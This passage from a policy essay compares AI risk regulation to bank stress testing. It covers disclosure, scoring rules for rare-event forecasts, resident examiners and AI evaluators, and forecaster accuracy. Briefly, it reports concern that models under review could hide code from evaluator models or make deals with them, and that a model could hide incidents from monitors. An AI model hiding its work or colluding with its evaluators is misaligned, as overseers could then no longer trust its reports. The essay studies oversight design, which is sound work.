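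The Fed adopted part of this in time for the 2026 test. On February 4, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalized scenarios substantially similar to those it had published for comment in October. It also froze banks' stress-related capital requirements until 2027 so that it could revise its models in response to comments. The Fed published the supporting models and data along with its replies, but it had not yet adopted the permanent disclosure process, which was open for comment until February 21.

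The case for openness is partly about fairness, because a bank's result helps set how much capital it must hold. If the Fed's model projects a fall of 3 percentage points in the capital ratio of a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, and the correct figure is 2.6, the bank has to hold $4 billion too much capital. The bank can't find the error if it can't see the model. The Fed also argues that banks could plan better and lend more if they knew how the test would treat each line of business. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* adds that academics and others might point out risks that supervisors have missed.

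But the same $4 billion is a reason for secrecy. If the model underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, a bank that can see this has a strong incentive to make more of those loans. American Action Forum warns that predictable scenarios make it easier for banks to tailor their portfolios to the test, and that some risks may move to less regulated markets. Banks may also use the comment period to argue for milder scenarios.

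The Fed's plan would partly remedy this by testing banks' balance sheets as of September 30 instead of December 31. The earlier date falls before the Fed publishes its proposed scenarios, so banks couldn't rearrange their loans in response to that year's scenario. They could still learn over several years how the model tends to behave. An AI regulator could similarly fix the list of models and safeguards that an estimate covers before it publishes the scenario.

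*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that secrecy has a drawback too. In the paper's theoretical model, a bank is more willing to take risks than the regulator would like. The bank games the regulator's model if it is revealed, but if it is kept secret, the bank doesn't know exactly how it will judge a risky investment and may avoid even investments that would benefit society.

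For example, suppose a bank would earn $10 million from a useful new type of loan if it passes the test and lose $20 million if it fails. If the bank sees a 40% chance of failing, it expects to lose $2 million, so it doesn't lend. If the regulator makes the test easier and the bank sees only a 20% chance of failing, it expects to gain $4 million and makes the loan. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be better than keeping the test completely secret and making it easier, for example if capital shortfalls aren't very costly. An AI catastrophe would be extremely harmful, so this particular argument for disclosure is weak for AI.

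If the regulator keeps its risk model secret, AI developers could become too cautious about the wrong things. A developer might stop doing research like Anthropic's on deliberately misaligned AI models if it didn't know whether the regulator counted that research as a danger or a safeguard. The regulator could publish how it treats safety research and incident reports, but keep secret the exact tests it uses to check filters.

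### Publishing the results

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) examines when a regulator should publish what it knows about individual banks. In the model, the regulator knows how strong each bank is and commits in advance to a disclosure rule. Each bank needs assets worth some minimum amount, and it can protect itself by selling its risky assets at a price that reflects what investors know.

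Suppose a bank needs assets worth at least 100 to be safe. Half the banks have assets worth 120 and the other half 90, but investors can't tell them apart, so they pay the average, 105, and every bank is safe. If the regulator publishes each bank's result, the weak half can get only 90 and falls short, so publishing can destroy a kind of insurance between banks.

In a crisis, disclosing nothing may be worse than disclosing everything. If half the banks are worth 110 and half are worth 70, the average is 90, so without disclosure no bank can reach the 100 it needs to be safe. Full disclosure saves the strong half. The regulator can save two thirds of the banks by giving a passing grade to all the strong ones and a third of the weak ones, because the average value of a bank that passes is then exactly 100. This simple rule works when banks don't know their own strength. If they do, a strong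 bank may refuse to sell at the average price, and the best rule can become much more complicated.

These results give an AI regulator little reason to hide a developer's weakness. Developers might share risk through liability insurance, and disclosure could make that insurance expensive for the weakest one. But most possible victims are outside the industry and can use the information to protect themselves. A hospital that stops relying on a poorly protected AI model usually makes itself safer, whereas customers who flee a weak bank can make it collapse. Goldstein and Leitner also assume that the regulator already knows the truth. An AI regulator would get much of its information from the developers, who may answer less frankly if they expect the result to be made public.

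The strongest reason to withhold information about a particular developer is that attackers could use it. Security researchers often deal with this risk by giving a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it. A regulator could do the same with a weak safeguard, as long as it also warned the people who would need to defend themselves in the meantime.

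## How can an estimate of an unprecedented event be checked?

A regulator can check an estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe by comparing its inputs with records, scoring the developer's forecasts of more frequent events, comparing developers with each other, and getting a second estimate from someone else. The regulator can learn more this way than by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, which is a very slow check. Each method catches some errors, but none tests the final probability directly.

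Suppose one developer puts the chance of a certain catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 5%, and ten years pass without it. The probability of this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the first estimate and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, under the second. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors the first estimate, is therefore only about 1.5. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the first a 60% chance. It would take about 73 years without the catastrophe to reach a ratio of 20, or about 750 years if the two estimates were 0.1% and 0.5%.

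Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. Developers replace their models so often that a year without a severe event in 2027 would be weak evidence about the risk from models in 2030.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happened. The rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who believes p but reports q expects a penalty of

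p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare events. If a developer believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.01%, its expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0001. If it reports 5%, the penalty rises by 0.0016, about 16 times as much, even though 5% is a fivefold exaggeration and 0.01% is a hundredfold understatement. Under the logarithmic score, the understatement adds the larger penalty (0.036 against 0.025), so this score suits a regulator who mainly worries about low estimates.

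Tail estimates need a different scoring rule. For a 95th percentile, the regulator could charge the developer 95 cents for every dollar by which the damage exceeds the estimate, and 5 cents for every dollar by which the damage falls short. The developer then does best by giving the figure it thinks the damage has a 5% chance of exceeding. But no scoring rule works if the developer cares more about avoiding a delay than about its score.

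People also tend to look at forecasts only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were later cleared. If only disasters count, a forecaster can do well by always predicting one. The paper demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated events:

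| Forecaster | Average error, all events | Average error, largest 5% of events |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Knows only the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Well informed, but adds 2.5 to every forecast | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerator is by far the worst overall and the best in the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues recommend keeping all the events in the calculation and giving more weight to what each forecast implied about large outcomes. One such score is

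∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no larger than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is no larger than z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) is 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it. Lower scores are better, and the exaggerator gets 0.575 while the well-informed forecaster gets 0.018. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a remedy for single-number forecasts.

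However, the forecaster who knows only the long-run average scores 0.019, almost the same as the well-informed one. The score can be used to detect false alarms, but even with 10,000 events it barely distinguishes forecasters who know about the tail from those who don't.

It is safer to group forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave than by what happened. After an AI disaster, a government would probably look for the developer that had predicted it, but that developer might predict a disaster every year. When forecasts are grouped by probability, if a developer gave 200 different events a 1% chance each, about two should occur. If ten occur, the events it rates at 1% happen closer to 5% of the time.

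### Checking the parts

Records can settle some disagreements quickly. Suppose the two developers agree that one in a hundred network break-ins leads to the catastrophe. The 1% estimate then implies an average of one break-in a year, and the 5% estimate implies five. A single year with one break-in favors the 1% estimate by about 11 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than ten years without a catastrophe.

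This catches a wrong count of break-ins, but it doesn't test the "one in a hundred" figure, which may matter most. In the power company example, most of the uncertainty came from the loss per successful attack, and a developer has no records of that.

Records of how safeguards perform have limits too. If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the regulator can be 95% confident that the success rate for such attempts is below about 0.3%. A developer that claims a rate of 0.001% would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to support it. Real attackers may also be better than the red team.

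Logs omit any incidents the monitors missed. The regulator can estimate how many were missed by planting fake incidents. If the monitors catch 15 of 20 planted incidents and have logged 30 real ones, about 40 real ones probably took place. The true number could be higher if real incidents are harder to spot than planted ones, as they would be if a model were hiding them.

Near-term forecasts can reveal overconfidence. Abaluck suggests forecasting "validation events" such as release dates, unreleased models' test scores and security incidents short of disaster. Suppose a developer's 95th percentiles are as poor as those of the ice sheet experts, and the true value exceeds them 19% of the time. In 50 forecasts, this should happen nine or ten times, versus two or three for a well-calibrated developer. A regulator who investigates after six or more such results would catch the overconfident developer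 93% of the time and wrongly suspect the well-calibrated one 4% of the time.

That would be a practical test, since 50 forecasts might take only a year. But the test assumes the forecasts are independent, and many would depend on how fast AI progresses. The developer can also influence some outcomes, for example by holding back a model until its forecast release date. And a developer may predict its own test scores perfectly without knowing anything about how an epidemic spreads.

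Comparing developers' answers catches odd assumptions and misread questions, but misses errors that the developers share. It can also show how much uncertainty one answer leaves out. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts about AI came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts, so a single expert's range would have left out much of the uncertainty.

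A second estimate from outside the company can reveal bias from self-interest as well as plain mistakes. It misses anything that both estimates leave out, and when the two disagree, the outsider isn't necessarily right. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes one such disagreement. Anthropic's tests showed that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in AI capabilities, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In October METR, which had internal data, judged that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Epoch may have been measuring something different, but a regulator who had trusted its finding could have been unprepared.

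### Resident examiners or AI evaluators

Two proposals would let the government make estimates from inside the companies. One, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would place standing teams of examiners at the developers, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. *The Frontier Scenario*, by the same group, describes a year at a fictional company, Unicorn AI, where 10 to 12 permanent examiners read internal test results and red-team reports and meet regularly with the safety team.

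Every quarter, Unicorn reports what share of its research computing runs autonomously and how much of the AI's output a human reviews. The examiners file their own estimates of both figures, and a wide gap is a warning sign. Examiners could file a median and a 95th percentile for a severe scenario in the same way, although the figures they estimate now don't measure harm. The examiners' separate estimates appear only in the story, not in the group's blueprint.

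The story calls this a "double-blind test", which seems too strong, since the examiners get much of their information from the company's records and staff. A second government team is more independent. It spends 30 days testing a new model without its safeguards, using tools the company has never seen, and finds that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests suggested.

The other proposal is Abaluck's scheme for AI evaluators with access to each developer's internal records. Several AI models with different origins would separately forecast dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and developers wouldn't know which models the agency was using. The two approaches have rather different weaknesses:

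| | Resident examiners | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What they estimate | How far research is automated and how much humans review | The probability of specified events |
| Access | Internal tests, reports and staff | Code, training runs and research notes |
| Coverage | A dozen people can read only a sample | They can read nearly everything, and update often |
| Security | An examiner could leak secrets or join a rival | A break-in could expose several developers' secrets at once |
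| Hidden information | Staff may mention it | They see only what is in the records |
| Likely blind spot | They may adopt the company's view | They may share the blind spots of the models they assess |

Neither proposal includes a budget. Unicorn is the twelfth company under the fictional law, so giving each company a team of twelve would require 144 examiners. At a guessed $400,000 each per year, they would cost about $58 million a year. The US government's AI testing center has a budget of $15 million (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*), enough for about three such teams. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year. AI evaluators might be cheaper to run, but the agency would also have to pay for secure facilities and for human forecasters to check the evaluators.

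To protect trade secrets, Abaluck would run the evaluators in a sealed environment with no outgoing network connection. If the government kept all the developers' code in one such environment, it would be a target for spies. If each developer hosted the evaluators itself, it would control the machines used to check its own work.

Both proposals would punish companies for deception. Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records, but would never penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone. Abaluck would go as far as criminal charges and the loss of permission to train frontier models. He also worries that the models under review could hide code from the evaluators or make deals with them, and he doubts that anyone can fully prevent models from hiding code.

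Examiners have an advantage here because they can notice things nobody wrote down. In the story, they would know that a test that used to take six weeks now takes two, and would ask why. This requires knowing the company well, which the blueprint somewhat limits by rotating examiners so that they don't grow too close to it. The two approaches could work well together, with AI evaluators searching the logs for anything odd and examiners finding out what the logs are missing.

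### How good are the forecasters?

When Abaluck wrote his proposal in June 2026, he thought the best human forecasters still beat the best AI models. More recent results are close to a tie. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, too little to tell who was really better. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

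A regulator shouldn't simply average the forecasts of every available AI bot. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

The evidence from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, is similar but weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment disputes the result in *Not So Fast* and reports that AI models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work. It sells superforecasts, though, and admits that its sample is small.

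Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and *The Copier Line* points out that forecasters see the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore do well by staying close to the market. Most events in a severe scenario have no market price to copy.

Both humans and AIs have done worse on questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress AI later made on four tests, and specialists gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects like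 climate and nuclear weapons. Individually, neither beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. A regulator could cheaply add such a trend line to the developers' forecasts as an extra forecast.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In a spring 2026 survey, specialists and superforecasters estimated the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median estimate was 3.4 hours among specialists and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

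That summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The post gives this as an example of how top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and these misses might all come from one big error about the speed of AI. But starting from historical averages, which works well elsewhere, may work badly for AI. In that case, a good record on elections and share prices is only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when a model could carry out the cloud attack.

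### From frequent events to rare ones

There is little evidence that people who are good at forecasting frequent events are also good at forecasting catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Accurate forecasters may still be good at estimating such risks, but a regulator can't use their short-term records to choose between one developer's estimate of 1% and another's of 5%.

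Forecasters can distinguish small probabilities when they have many similar events to learn from. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a study of geopolitical forecasts in which vague words and coarse scales made forecasts less accurate. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Friedman, said the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But atrocities have happened many times in many countries, so forecasters can study past cases.

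Tournaments can reward habits that are bad for estimating rare events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of bots from fall 2025 found that limiting how extreme a prediction could be was the strongest predictor of success among the winners. The limit protects a bot from a large scoring penalty when a confident prediction is wrong, but a bot that never goes below 1% would give the same estimate for a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in 10,000.

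The direction of the error may depend on the question. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, but the ice sheet experts often put their 95th percentiles too low. A developer might therefore give too high a probability if asked for the chance of damage above $90 billion, and too low a figure if asked for the 95th percentile of damage. The regulator could ask both questions and check whether the answers contradict each other.

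Conditional questions are another weak point, and a severe scenario is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the models have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters. They are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test AI forecasts. Researchers can replay a game thousands of times from the same position, so an event with a 1% chance will occur about 100 times in 10,000 games. They can also change one decision and see what difference it makes. This is one of the few ways to check a small probability directly, but skill at forecasting Freeciv may not carry over to bioterrorism.

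### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer-prediction methods score each answer by comparing it with other people's answers, so they can be used even when nobody knows what really happened. The simplest version pays people for agreeing. Suppose a regulator asks each developer whether a risk is "high" or "low" and pays $1 million if its answer matches that of a randomly chosen rival. A developer with alarming test results thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival's results are alarming too. If the rival is honest, "high" earns $600,000 on average and "low" earns $400,000, so the developer expects to earn more by answering honestly.

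But if all the developers agree to say "low", each gets the full $1 million. The method also fails when one developer discovers a danger that it believes nobody else has noticed. That developer expects its rivals to say "low", so it earns more by saying "low" too, although its evidence is what the regulator most needs.

A cleverer method is the Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioral scientist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The first part of the score is

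ln(actual share who gave this answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of a hundred experts say a risk is above 1%, but the average prediction was that 15% would say so. Those experts score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or 0.69. If the average prediction for the other answer was 85%, the remaining experts score −0.19. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

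The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately considers the risk high usually expects that view to be more common than others predict.

All of these methods are hard to apply to frontier developers. The truth serum works best with many respondents who start from similar beliefs and answer independently. With five developers, a single response changes the share choosing an answer by 20 percentage points. The companies also know each other well, and most would prefer the answers to be low. A $1 million bonus wouldn't persuade a company to risk a delay that would cost it $500 million.

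Scoring developers against a large panel of outsiders would probably be better. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar when it asks its panelists how likely it is that most of them will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance, and the panel's later opinion settles the question. A regulator could ask developers to predict how a panel of biologists and security experts will rate a risk in two years, after seeing more evidence. This would catch a developer whose answers are far from informed opinion, but not a mistake the panel shares.

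The regulator would have to report the answers carefully. If a developer predicts that 20% of the panel will call a risk severe, it isn't giving a 20% chance of a severe event. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict each other's answers.
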